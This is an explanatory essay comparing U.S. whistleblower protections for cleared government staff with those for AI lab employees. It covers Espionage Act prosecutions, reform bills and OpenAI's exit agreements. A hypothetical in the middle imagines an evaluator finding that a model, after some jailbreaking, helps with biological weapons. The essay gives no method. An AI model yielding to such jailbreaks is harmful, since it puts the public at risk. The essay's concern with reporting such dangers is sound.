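# Whistleblower protections for cleared government employees and for AI lab staff

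## What whistleblower protection is, and who the two groups of insiders are

Whistleblower protection is the part of employment law that forbids employers from punishing people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) defines whistleblowers as employees who report misconduct or illegal activity by their employers. The Continental Congress passed the first American whistleblower measure in 1778, when it resolved that everyone in the service of the states had a duty to report misconduct by officials. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) explains that for a long time such measures had no enforcement procedure. The modern rights of federal employees date mainly from the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 and the Whistleblower Protection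 Act of 1989.

Private-sector workers still have no general federal whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork in which Congress has protected railway workers in one statute and food-plant workers in another, states have added their own laws, and judges have filled some of the gaps. No federal whistleblower statute is specific to the technology industry.

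The patchwork of laws matters for AI because the people best placed to notice a dangerous system are usually bound to secrecy. Some hold a security clearance and build, test or oversee AI for the government. Others work at labs, the private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable models. Different laws apply to the two groups, and it is not obvious which group could report a danger at less risk.

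### Five questions

*Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a fact sheet from the U.S. House of Representatives' whistleblower office, compares federal laws feature by feature. These features can be reduced to five questions.

1. Who is speaking? The Whistleblower Protection Act covers current and former federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, with some large exceptions.
2. What about? Under the same Act, the employee must reasonably believe that the information shows a breach of law, an official's misuse of power, serious mismanagement or waste of public money, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".
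3. To whom? Some laws protect a report only if it goes to Congress or to an inspector general, an official inside an agency who investigates wrongdoing there and reports to its head and to Congress. Others allow a wider audience.
4. What may the employer not do in return? Laws typically forbid dismissal as retaliation, meaning punishment for the disclosure. Some reach a suspension only if it lasts long enough.
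5. What remedy does the employee have? It may be reinstatement, back pay or legal fees, and the route to it may be a jury trial or only an administrative hearing.

A protected disclosure is a report whose speaker, content and recipient all meet the law's requirements. If any one of them does not, the speaker usually has no protection, even if the warning is true and the punishment harsh. For example, the Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover contractors' employees, so a contractor's engineer who reports a real danger to the right inspector general has to look for protection under a different statute.

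Even when a disclosure is protected, the law may do little for the whistleblower if its provisions on retaliation or remedies are weak. An employer can open an investigation into the whistleblower and let it run for years. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, the employee can challenge that investigation only once it leads to something like a dismissal. Deadlines for filing a claim range from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act. According to the U.S. House of Representatives fact sheet, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act prohibits retaliation but gives the employee no way to seek relief.

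### People with security clearances

Classified information is information the government has formally marked as damaging to national security if released. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) sets out three levels. Releasing confidential material would cause damage, releasing secret material would cause serious damage, and releasing top secret material would cause "exceptionally grave damage". Further restrictions apply to intelligence sources and methods and to some especially sensitive programs.

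A security clearance is the government's finding that a person is eligible to see such material. To see a particular file, the holder must also need the information for her work and must first sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal it. Only an agency can start the clearance process, so nobody can get a clearance independently before applying for jobs. With limited exceptions, only U.S. citizens qualify.

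In 2019, 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information, 1.3 million of them at the top secret level. That was the latest total the government had published when ClearanceJobs (2022) wrote about it. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, estimated that government employees made up two-thirds to three-quarters of clearance holders in fiscal year 2016, which would leave a million or more contractors. Both figures are old, but they give a sense of the group's size.

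Which whistleblower law covers a cleared worker depends on the employer, not the clearance. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most civil servants in executive agencies, including many civilians at the Department of Defense. It excludes the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the FBI and several other intelligence bodies by name, and the President can exclude other units whose main work is intelligence. Intelligence officers must rely on separate intelligence statutes, uniformed personnel on the Military Whistleblower Protection Act, and contractors' staff on provisions written for contractors.

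The Whistleblower Protection Act also excludes posts with significant policy-making or policy-advising duties. Agencies can now place career staff in Schedule Policy/Career, a category that falls under this exclusion. It could include people who work on AI policy, such as an official who advises on whether a model is safe to use.

### AI lab staff

Most lab employees in the United States work at will, which means either side can end the employment at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law such as a whistleblower statute forbids the reason. Courts in many states also bar dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether a case will qualify. Most career civil servants are in a stronger position because they can appeal a removal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency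 that hears federal employment cases.

Lab staff also owe duties of confidentiality, but these come from contracts rather than government classification. They can still be strict. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that staff at Google DeepMind's London office were frustrated in November 2026 with legally binding limits on what they could say in public.

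Much of the pay at AI labs comes as equity, meaning shares, options or similar claims on the company's value. Equity usually vests, so the employee comes to own it in stages. Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes the standard model as four years with a one-year "cliff". An employee with a $1.2 million grant on those terms keeps nothing if she leaves after eleven months. At twelve months she owns $300,000 of it, and if the rest vests monthly, she gains another $25,000 each month after that. If the company dismisses her after two years, she forfeits the remaining $600,000.

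OpenAI halved the waiting period before new employees' equity begins to vest in April 2025 and ended it that December, according to Fortune (2025). New recruits there now stand to lose less if they are dismissed early, but their unvested equity can still be very large. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, put the company's staff at about 4,000. For Anthropic, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent is equity. That is roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity.

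Many lab employees are not U.S. citizens and depend on their employer to sponsor their visas, so being fired may mean having to leave the country and pursue a retaliation claim from abroad. Cleared employees rarely face this threat because nearly all of them are citizens.

### One evaluator, two employers

For example, an evaluator who tests AI models for dangerous abilities might find that, with a little jailbreaking (wording requests to get past a model's safeguards), a new model gives effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Her managers read her write-up and decide to use the model anyway, which no law clearly forbids. The Institute for Law & AI uses almost the same example to show a gap in California's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of broken laws.

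Suppose she works at a private lab in California and the model goes on sale. Now suppose she works for a government agency and holds a clearance, her test results are classified, and the agency uses the model in its own operations. The danger and the evidence are the same in both cases.

An evaluator's legal protection can be uncertain even before she speaks to anyone outside. If she works at the lab, finding dangers is her job. Ganz and Koch point out that states do not consistently protect reports made as part of a person's job, known as "duty speech", and that an employer can argue she was doing ordinary work rather than whistleblowing. If she works for an outside testing firm, a law that covers only the lab's own employees does not protect her. SB 53, California's AI safety law, adds some protection for reports of catastrophic risk, within narrow limits.

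If the Whistleblower Protection Act covers her at the agency, the managers would probably describe their choice as policy. The Act does not protect communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority" unless the employee reasonably believes that they reveal one of the wrongs or dangers it lists. Her protection would then depend on whether the model's help with a weapon is a substantial and specific danger, and she could at least argue that it is. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a 2024 open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

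### Telling a manager, an official or the public

People often use "whistleblowing" for three acts that the law treats separately. The evaluator could take her finding to someone inside the organisation, such as a more senior manager. She could take it to an official with power to investigate, such as an inspector general, a regulator or a member of Congress. Or she could tell the public, through a journalist or her own post.

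Reporting internally is the mildest of these, but the law has not always protected it. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears many federal employment cases, once held that telling a wrongdoer about his own misconduct did not count as a disclosure. Congress overturned that rule in 2012, so a civil servant's report to her supervisor now counts even if the supervisor took part in the conduct. California's general statute also protects internal reports if they concern a violation of law.

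An insider who reports secret information to an official must use an authorised channel, meaning a recipient the law allows the insider to give it to. A clearance alone does not make an official an authorised channel.

Going public is the most dangerous course for the evaluator at the agency, since revealing classified information to the press can be a crime under the Espionage Act. But a civil servant with unclassified evidence may be able to go to a newspaper, because the Whistleblower Protection Act protects disclosures to any audience unless a law specifically prohibits them or an executive order requires the information to stay secret. Ganz and Koch advise legislators against a right of public disclosure on the ground that it is unprecedented in the United States. That description is too broad given the protection civil servants have, though it is much more accurate for staff at private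 labs.

### Safe to make, or acted on

A report is safe to make if the person who makes it isn't punished, or can have the punishment reversed. That protection doesn't ensure that anyone addresses the danger. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft of state AI policy, Bullock and Arnold (2025) suggested that handling a report well may be even more important than protecting the person who made it. They wrote that without a clear chain of command for such information, it may end up "underutilized or ignored". In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and likewise concluded that a program needs enough staff and money to work well.

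Ganz and Koch say the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the expectation that nothing will happen. They give no figures to support that ranking, but it is plausible, because few people will risk a career for a report they expect to go unread.

*Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes the case of a technologist who joined the Department of Veterans Affairs in October 2020 to help speed up decisions on disability benefits. He tested an AI tool that the department expected to save three to five days per decision. His analysis of 716,000 claims showed that the tool slowed decisions by five days on average, and by nine weeks in complicated cases. He told his supervisor in March 2021 and published a blog post, with the department's approval, in April. The department then returned the tool to production in a new version with the same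 underlying classifier. He went to the chief technology officer in May.

By July the department had withdrawn the tool, conceding that it probably did not shorten waiting times. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer recommended ending the whistleblower's contract, and the department removed him on July 7, although his performance rating was "Fully Successful". The Merit Systems Protection Board dismissed his appeal without deciding whether the removal was retaliation. In September 2026, more than five years after he lost the job, the Federal Circuit ruled that the Board should have heard the appeal, and his case is still undecided. His warning had its effect within months. He was an ordinary federal worker whose evidence was unclassified and whose agency had cleared his blog post.

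### The claim that government staff have it better

His experience fits poorly with the common view that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public-sector employees than for private-sector ones. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) state this view in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested. They cite two articles from 2025, by Michelle Nie and Henry Wu, and do not argue the point further.

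The generalisation that government employees are better protected than private ones is partly right. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of dangers that break no law, and no federal statute does the same for lab staff. But the generalisation compares whole sectors, and the people who matter here are not typical of either. Bommasani and colleagues note that intelligence employees and military personnel, who are likely to handle classified AI work, fall outside the Act. On the private side, Bullock and Arnold objected that the draft did not mention California's general whistleblower statute, which protects private and public employees alike and applies to much of the AI industry. The whistleblower section of the final version still omits it. Compared with someone at a San Francisco lab, a benefits analyst at Veterans Affairs could easily be better protected while an evaluator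 at the National Security Agency is not.

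## Classified information and the criminal penalties for telling the public

If the evaluator at the agency told the public, prosecutors would have to choose among overlapping statutes, because no single federal law covers all disclosures of classified information. Prosecutors frequently choose the Espionage Act, which Congress passed in 1917 when the country entered the First World War, according to Mulligan and Elsea's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2023).

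The Espionage Act provisions that matter most for insiders are sections 793(d), 793(e) and 798 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Each carries up to ten years in prison per count. They apply to "whoever" reveals the information, so an engineer at a private lab who gets a clearance for a government contract faces the same penalties as a civil servant. A lab employee who has never held government secrets may break a contract, and in some cases criminal trade secret law, if she describes her company's model to a reporter, but she will not normally violate the Espionage Act.

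### What prosecutors must prove

Section 793(d) covers people who had the information lawfully, as most insiders do. Judge Leonie Brinkema, who presided over the case of the former CIA officer John Kiriakou in 2012, cited an appeals court's list of four elements that the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt:

1. The defendant lawfully had access to information relating to the national defense.
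2. She had reason to believe that someone could use it to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation.
3. She wilfully communicated it.
4. The person who received it was not entitled to it.

To prove that information relates to the national defense, the government must show that it kept the information closely held and that disclosure was at least potentially damaging to the United States or useful to an enemy. It need not show that any harm followed. Classification is strong evidence on both points, but it isn't the same as relating to the national defense, and the jury decides whether the government has proved its case on each. Mulligan and Elsea write that, in practice, courts seem to accept the government's claims about the damage without much discussion.

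"Wilfully" means the defendant intended to do something she knew the law forbids. Someone who has had security training and signed a secrecy agreement will struggle to deny that she knew.

The "reason to believe" requirement applies only to information passed on in intangible form, such as in conversation, and not to documents, photographs or other physical items. The evaluator would therefore be easier to convict if she handed a reporter her test report than if she described the results from memory.

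Section 793(e) has almost the same elements but covers people who hold the material without authorisation. It also criminalises wilfully keeping the material instead of returning it to the official entitled to receive it, so prosecutors can charge someone who took documents home and never gave them to anyone.

Section 798 is narrower, covering only classified information about codes, ciphers and the interception of communications. It is stricter in one respect, because the classification itself is an element of the offense and prosecutors need not prove a link to national defense. Mulligan and Elsea read the section as also requiring that the disclosure be prejudicial to the United States or benefit a foreign government to U.S. detriment. The wording in the U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship* chapter could also mean that this condition applies only to those who "use" the information, not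 to those who publish it. If the evaluator's tests concerned a model's skill at breaking ciphers rather than its knowledge of biology, this section could also apply to her. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law, describes the section's one explicit exception as allowing disclosure in response to a lawful request from a House or Senate committee.

Suppose the evaluator gave her findings on biological weapons to a newspaper. She had lawful access, she knew the disclosure was illegal, and the reporter had no clearance. Prosecutors would also have to prove that she had reason to expect harm from the disclosure, and her own warning would be strong evidence of that. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a description of how to get that help could plainly be useful to a foreign nation. The more serious the danger, the easier the proof would be. She would have a better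 argument if she disclosed only that the agency had overruled a failed test, without the method, but she would still be making it as a criminal defendant.

### Why good motives are no defence

None of the elements concerns the defendant's motive. The leading decision on motive involved Samuel Loring Morison, a naval intelligence analyst. In July 1984 he took secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier from a colleague's desk, cut off the borders printed with the warnings, and mailed the photographs to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine. A jury convicted him in 1985.

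Morison argued on appeal that Congress had aimed these provisions at spies, and that he had leaked to the press, not a foreign government. Judge Donald Russell (1988), writing for the Fourth Circuit in *United States v. Morison*, rejected the argument. The provisions cover disclosure to anyone "not entitled to receive it", and a separate provision, section 794, deals with passing secrets to foreign governments and carries penalties up to death. Russell found nothing in the legislative record that exempted leaks to the press. He also did not accept that the First Amendment shields an intelligence employee who takes secret files and gives them to a journalist. The Fourth Circuit includes Maryland and Virginia, where the National Security Agency, the CIA and the Pentagon are based, so the decision binds trial courts where many cleared people work.

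Morison also said he had wanted to alert the public to a Soviet naval build-up. The trial judge struck out testimony about his patriotism, and the Fourth Circuit upheld that ruling. He was an unconvincing whistleblower because *Jane's* had paid him for earlier material, he wanted a full-time job there, and he pointed investigators to two colleagues when questioned. But the court's reading of the statute did not depend on his bad character, and later judges have applied it to defendants with much better motives.

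In 2006, one Virginia trial judge did treat motive as relevant, in a case against two lobbyists accused of passing on secrets they had heard from a Defense Department official. The judge held that for intangible information, the government must prove a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or aid a foreign government. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009.

Kiriakou relied on that ruling in 2012, when he asked for government documents that might support a good-faith defence. Brinkema refused because the lobbyists had been outsiders, whereas Kiriakou was a government employee trained in the classification system. She also quoted a 1949 congressional report saying that section 793(d) requires no intent to harm because it deals with people in a closer relationship to the government "which they seek to betray". She concluded that any "salutary motive" was irrelevant. Other courts need not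 follow her ruling, because it came from a trial court, and the Supreme Court has not decided the question. But she found no binding decision that allowed a good-faith defence, and military courts had reached the same conclusion as she did.

A jury may therefore never hear why the defendant acted. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971, said in 2022 that no whistleblower charged under the Act "has had, or could have, a fair trial", as Common Dreams reported. Ellsberg avoided conviction because the judge ended his trial over the government's break-in at his psychiatrist's office and its undisclosed phone taps. Mulligan and Elsea found that no leaker has ever won an acquittal on the ground that the public interest justified the disclosure. A good motive can persuade a judge to pass a lighter sentence, but only after the defendant has been convicted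 of a felony.

### The secrecy agreement and prepublication review

The evaluator signed a non-disclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, to get access to classified files. It binds her for life unless the government releases her in writing. She also agreed that she could lose her clearance and her job if she breached it, and that any money she earned from a breach would belong to the government.

The form also helps prosecutors. Morison had signed an earlier agreement of this kind, acknowledging that unauthorised disclosure could violate laws including sections 793 and 798. Russell cited it as notice to Morison of his obligations.

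Since 2012 a federal statute has required government secrecy agreements to carry a statement about whistleblowing, and Standard Form 312 includes it. Under the statement, the agreement does not override an employee's existing rights to communicate with Congress, to report wrongdoing or a substantial and specific danger to an inspector general, or to use "any other whistleblower protection". A manager who tells the evaluator that her signature bars her from speaking to an inspector general is therefore wrong. But the statement only preserves rights that other laws create, and no law gives her a right to tell a newspaper classified information.

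Many cleared people must also submit their writing to the government before anyone else sees it, which is called prepublication review. Standard Form 312 requires signers to check when they are unsure whether something is classified, but the general duty to submit comes from agencies such as the CIA and from the separate agreement for the most sensitive intelligence. The general duty also normally lasts for life.

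The Supreme Court upheld the duty to submit writing for review before publication in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it to the agency first, although his agreement required him to. The government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information, but the Court still allowed it to take all his profits from the book because he had broken the agreement.

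If such an agreement covers the evaluator and she moves to a university, she would have to send the agency any article she wrote about its handling of AI for review, even if she used only public facts. She would keep her right to criticise the agency. In an earlier CIA case, which Russell quotes, the Fourth Circuit held that a former officer may write about the agency and criticise it "as any other citizen may", provided he leaves out classified information that is not already public. But a warning about a fast-moving technology can lose much of its value during that review.

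### Thomas Drake, who went to the inspector general first

Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, raised his concerns through official channels, as leakers are often told they should have done. The government later charged him with keeping some of the paperwork from that process.

In 2002 three former officials of the agency and Diane Roark, a former congressional staff member, complained to an inspector general about Trailblazer, an expensive data-analysis program that they considered badly mismanaged. Drake still worked at the agency and gathered material for the inquiry. The inspector general wrote a report, but the government did not release it. According to Washingtonian's *Indictment Continues Obama Administration's War on Leaks* (2011), everyone involved then realized that official channels would not bring their concerns the attention they had hoped for. Drake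 later talked to a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*. He told federal agents that he had given her nothing classified.

In July 2007 the FBI raided the homes of the four people who had signed the complaint, and that November it raided Drake's. Investigators suspected that he had helped *The New York Times* with its 2005 story about a possibly illegal surveillance program. Prosecutors never charged him with that, but in April 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten felony counts connected with the *Sun*. Five were Espionage Act counts under section 793(e), which accused him of wilfully keeping documents, not of handing them over.

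Three of the five documents came from boxes in Drake's basement and two from his e-mail archive. The boxes held copies of some of the less sensitive material he had collected for the Trailblazer inquiry, according to a press account quoted by the blog emptywheel, and the inspector general's office told complainants on its website to keep copies. Drake said that if any of the material was classified, he had not realised it.

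Drake's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the Espionage Act counts, but the judge refused in April 2011 and held that section 793(e) was neither too vague nor too broad, as the Knight Institute's *United States v. Drake* (2011) records. Drake had stronger arguments on the facts. J. William Leonard, who had run the federal office that oversees classification, examined the document behind the first count. In his opinion it contained "absolutely no classified information", according to *Defendant's Motion for Relief from Protective Order*, a filing by Drake's lawyers. The defence also gathered evidence that the agency, Congress and the White House had already discussed the supposedly secret material in public, so it was not closely held.

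The judge then ruled that the government's proposed substitutes for secret documents would not let Drake present his case properly. In June 2011 prosecutors settled for Drake's guilty plea to one misdemeanor, exceeding his authorised use of an agency computer. The judge sentenced him to a year of probation and 240 hours of community service, declined to add a fine, and reportedly called the government's treatment of Drake "unconscionable".

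Drake avoided prison because the documents turned out not to be very secret, not because he had first gone to an inspector general. If the papers in his basement had held real secrets, his cooperation with the inquiry would not have been a defence for keeping them at home. The evaluator's test results could easily be real secrets, so she should not take home copies of classified evidence, even to support a report that the law fully protects.

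### The leak prosecutions

For decades the government rarely prosecuted anyone for leaking to the press. Morison's was only the second case of its kind. The CIA's *U.S. v. Morison*, a memorandum on the decision, records that one of the judges tried to reassure journalists by stressing how hard it is to prosecute their sources. That reassurance is less convincing now. Of the 16 cases that Mulligan and Elsea selected for discussion, three began before 2009 and 13 since.

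Investigators have also become better at finding sources. They identified Donald Sachtleben, a former FBI bomb technician, after secretly obtaining the records of 20 telephone lines used by the Associated Press and its reporters. The Justice Department largely stopped demanding reporters' records in 2021, but Attorney General Pam Bondi reversed that policy in 2025.

The table lists the best-known cases and that of Jeffrey Sterling, a CIA officer who had also used an official channel first. In the final column, "whistleblower" has its ordinary sense, whether or not any statute protected the person. The Justice Department announced Daniel Hale's sentence in July 2021 and Jack Teixeira's in November 2024. The other entries up to Reality Winner are based on Mulligan and Elsea.

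| Defendant | Main charges | Official channel first? | Result | Sentence | Whistleblower? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Drake, NSA | Keeping documents, 793(e) | Yes, an inspector general | Guilty plea to a misdemeanor | 1 year's probation, 240 hours' community service | Yes |
| Jeffrey Sterling, CIA | Espionage Act and other felonies | Yes, a Senate committee | Guilty at trial on nine counts | 42 months | Disputed |
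| John Kiriakou, CIA | 793(d), naming a covert officer, false statements | None known | Guilty plea to naming the officer | 30 months | Disputed |
| Chelsea Manning, Army | Espionage Act under military law, aiding the enemy | No formal report known | Guilty of all but aiding the enemy | 35 years, commuted in 2017 | In part |
| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | 793(d), 798, theft | Disputed | No trial; now a Russian citizen | None | In part |
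| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | 793(e) | None known | Guilty plea | 63 months | Borderline |
| Daniel Hale, Air Force and contractor | 793, 798, theft | None known | Guilty plea to one 793(e) count | 45 months | Yes |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard | 793 | None known | Guilty plea | 15 years | No |
| John Bolton, White House | Transmitting and keeping defense information | None known | Guilty | 6 months, $2.25 million fine | No |
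| Ian Brinksman, CIA contractor | Transmitting defense information | None alleged | Charged in October 2026 | None yet | Unclear |

Teixeira was not trying to expose misconduct when he posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects in an online chat group. Neither was Bolton, a former national security adviser, when he sent classified information to relatives, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (2026). The Highland County Press reported the fine in *Former U.S. National Security Advisor John R. Bolton II sentenced*.

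The disputed cases are harder to judge. Sterling told the Senate Intelligence Committee that a CIA operation to pass flawed nuclear blueprints to Iran was dangerous, and was later convicted of describing it to a reporter. Kiriakou believed the CIA had singled him out for criticising it publicly, but he pleaded guilty to giving a journalist the name of a covert officer. The files Manning leaked included video of an airstrike that killed civilians and more than 250,000 diplomatic cables, most of which revealed no wrongdoing. Winner leaked a report about Russian attempts to hack American voting systems. It exposed a foreign government's conduct rather than her employer's, though she has said that the public "was being lied to". Snowden says he raised his concerns inside the National Security Agency before he leaked details of its surveillance programs, but the agency disputes this.

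Brinksman's case is the newest, and the allegations are unproven. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) alleges that Brinksman, a software developer with a top secret clearance, gave secrets to a romantic partner, knowing that she meant to publish them. According to Gosztola's *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (2026), the material came from at least five CIA reports on Israel and the war with Iran. Prosecutors say he went far outside his own duties to get it, which would set him apart from an evaluator who reveals her own results.

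Sentences do not correspond to the public value of the information disclosed. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, gave classified information to his biographer, with whom he was having an affair. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received probation and a $100,000 fine. Winner, a junior contractor who leaked one report, received more than five years. When Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan asked President Clinton to pardon Morison, he wrote that prosecuting leakers evenhandedly "could imperil an entire administration", because officials leak so often. Clinton granted the pardon in 2001. An employee thinking about going to the press therefore cannot predict whether prosecutors will charge her, but if they do, the usual outcome is a guilty plea and a prison term.

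### The argument over a public-interest defence

Judge Harvie Wilkinson, who agreed with Russell in Morison's case but wrote separately, argued that courts should not create an excuse for leaks that do more good than harm. An employee who reveals one satellite photograph may not know what else it gives away. An adversary can learn from it how to hide from the satellite, ruining a system that was expected to work for years. Other leaks can get agents killed or stop foreign governments from confiding in American diplomats. Wilkinson thought that excusing Morison would turn every cleared worker into "a veritable satrap", able to undo what elected officials had decided. He also thought that judges could not repair the damage because they lack the expertise to weigh it.

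With a public-interest defence, a jury rather than the employee would decide whether the disclosure was justified. She would still be arrested and tried, and if the jury disagreed with her, she could go to prison for ten years. Few people would leak casually on those terms. Juries in these cases already have to decide whether a disclosure was potentially damaging, so it's hard to see why they could not also consider what the public gained from it.

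Wilkinson's argument is also stronger about the harm of a disclosure than about the danger being disclosed. The evaluator ran the tests, so she probably understands the model's behaviour better than the managers who overruled her. She is less likely to know whether publication would expose an intelligence source or tip off a hostile government looking for the same weakness. That gap in her knowledge is a good reason to make a defendant show that the benefit outweighed the harm, but a weaker reason to keep the jury from hearing about the benefit at all.

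Wilkinson acknowledged that governments tend to withhold disquieting news, that the public can't hold officials to account for what it doesn't know, and that the people who classify documents may be far down the bureaucracy. He deferred to the government anyway because he thought the alternative was worse.

The other argument for the present law is that cleared employees do not need to go to the press because they can take secrets to an inspector general or to Congress. On this view, the Espionage Act still lets employees give a warning and only limits who may hear it first, and people with clearances can investigate without revealing secrets to the country's enemies.

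Drake and Sterling are counterexamples. Both used a lawful channel, were not satisfied with the outcome, and later faced felony charges after talking to reporters. Their cases show that the existence of a channel is not enough, though they don't show that channels usually fail, because a successful confidential report may never become public. The argument for punishing a defendant regardless of motive is much weaker unless the channel was open to her, someone there had the power to act, and using it was reasonably safe. If those conditions were met, a law could fairly require her to have tried the channel before claiming a public-interest defence.

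### Reform bills

A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Daniel Ellsberg Press Freedom and Whistleblower Protection Act of 2026*, would create such a defence. Representative Rashida Tlaib introduced it on March 12, 2026 with six co-sponsors. It would make four main changes:

- Under sections 793(d), 793(e) and 798, prosecutors would have to prove a specific intent to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation.
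- Those three provisions would apply only to people who had official access to classified information and had signed a secrecy agreement.
- Defendants would have the right to testify about their purpose.
- Defendants could escape conviction by showing that they acted in order to tell the public about a violation of law, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

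The last item would cover the evaluator's warning even though no law clearly forbids the agency's use of the model. She might not need that item, because the new intent requirement would already defeat most prosecutions of people who meant to help the public.

The bill does not address Wilkinson's concern, however. The defence depends only on the defendant's purpose, not on how much harm the disclosure did, whether she could have revealed less, or whether she tried an inspector general first. An employee who published a working method for making a weapon, to prove that a model would supply it, could claim the defence as easily as one who published only a warning. A narrower version that took harm into account and required employees to try a workable channel first would be easier to justify.

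As of June 2026, wtfvote.us' status page for the bill, *Daniel Ellsberg Press Freedom and Whistleblower Protection Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action after its referral to the House Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

Earlier attempts also failed. Representative Tulsi Gabbard proposed a similar reform in 2020. The House Rules Committee blocked a later Tlaib amendment as out of order, according to The Dissenter's *US Congresswoman Tlaib Reintroduces Amendment To Reform Espionage Act*. A more cautious 2020 bill from Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ro Khanna, which also did not become law, would have protected journalists but given their sources no public-interest defence. According to the bill's summary, quoted in The Dissenter's *Proposed Reform To US Espionage Act Would Create Public Interest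 Defense*, everyone convicted under the Act so far would still have been convicted.

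## Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements at AI companies

The bills to reform the Espionage Act would do little for the evaluator at the private lab, because her duty of secrecy comes from a contract with her employer. She may have signed both a non-disclosure agreement, which covers confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company, even with information that is already public.

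Suppose the evaluator leaves and posts online that the company's published test results show it released this model too early. The results are public, so she has not breached her non-disclosure agreement, but she would breach a non-disparagement agreement. If she added that her managers had overruled a failed test, she would probably breach both.

Until May 2024, many people who left OpenAI had apparently agreed not to criticise the company, whereas former CIA officers remain free to criticise their agency.

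### OpenAI's exit papers

From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post that quotes the main clauses. Those who signed agreed not to make disparaging statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and accepted unlimited liability for any damages OpenAI might suffer if they broke the agreement. They also had to keep its terms secret, so they could not explain their silence.

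Employers often offer severance pay in return for promises like these. OpenAI instead used equity that its staff had already earned. In the earlier example of a $1.2 million grant, an employee who left after two years and refused to sign could lose even the $600,000 that had vested.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit paperwork. He left because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it tried to build AI systems generally smarter than humans. In a public statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote that the company's paperwork and messages made it clear he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise the company mattered more. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it made up about 85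 percent of his family's net worth.

On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms of OpenAI's agreement in Vox. She reported that even acknowledging the agreement violated it, and that an employee who signed and later broke it could also lose all her vested equity (quoted in Willison, 2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the provision embarrassing and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*).

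A second Vox story made that reply harder to believe. Piper had obtained company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back equity. She also reported that when employees objected to losing their shares, OpenAI threatened to exclude them from future share sales instead. That threat was serious because OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so employees can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale.

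Altman's signature shows that he approved the powers, but not that he knew how managers were using them. According to Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman in an April 2025 court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew. Markov made the declaration in support of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and it remains one side's account.

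### What OpenAI gave up in May 2024

OpenAI backed down on May 23, six days after the first story. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company told former staff it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also said it would remove the non-disparagement language from its standard exit papers. It released former employees from their existing non-disparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

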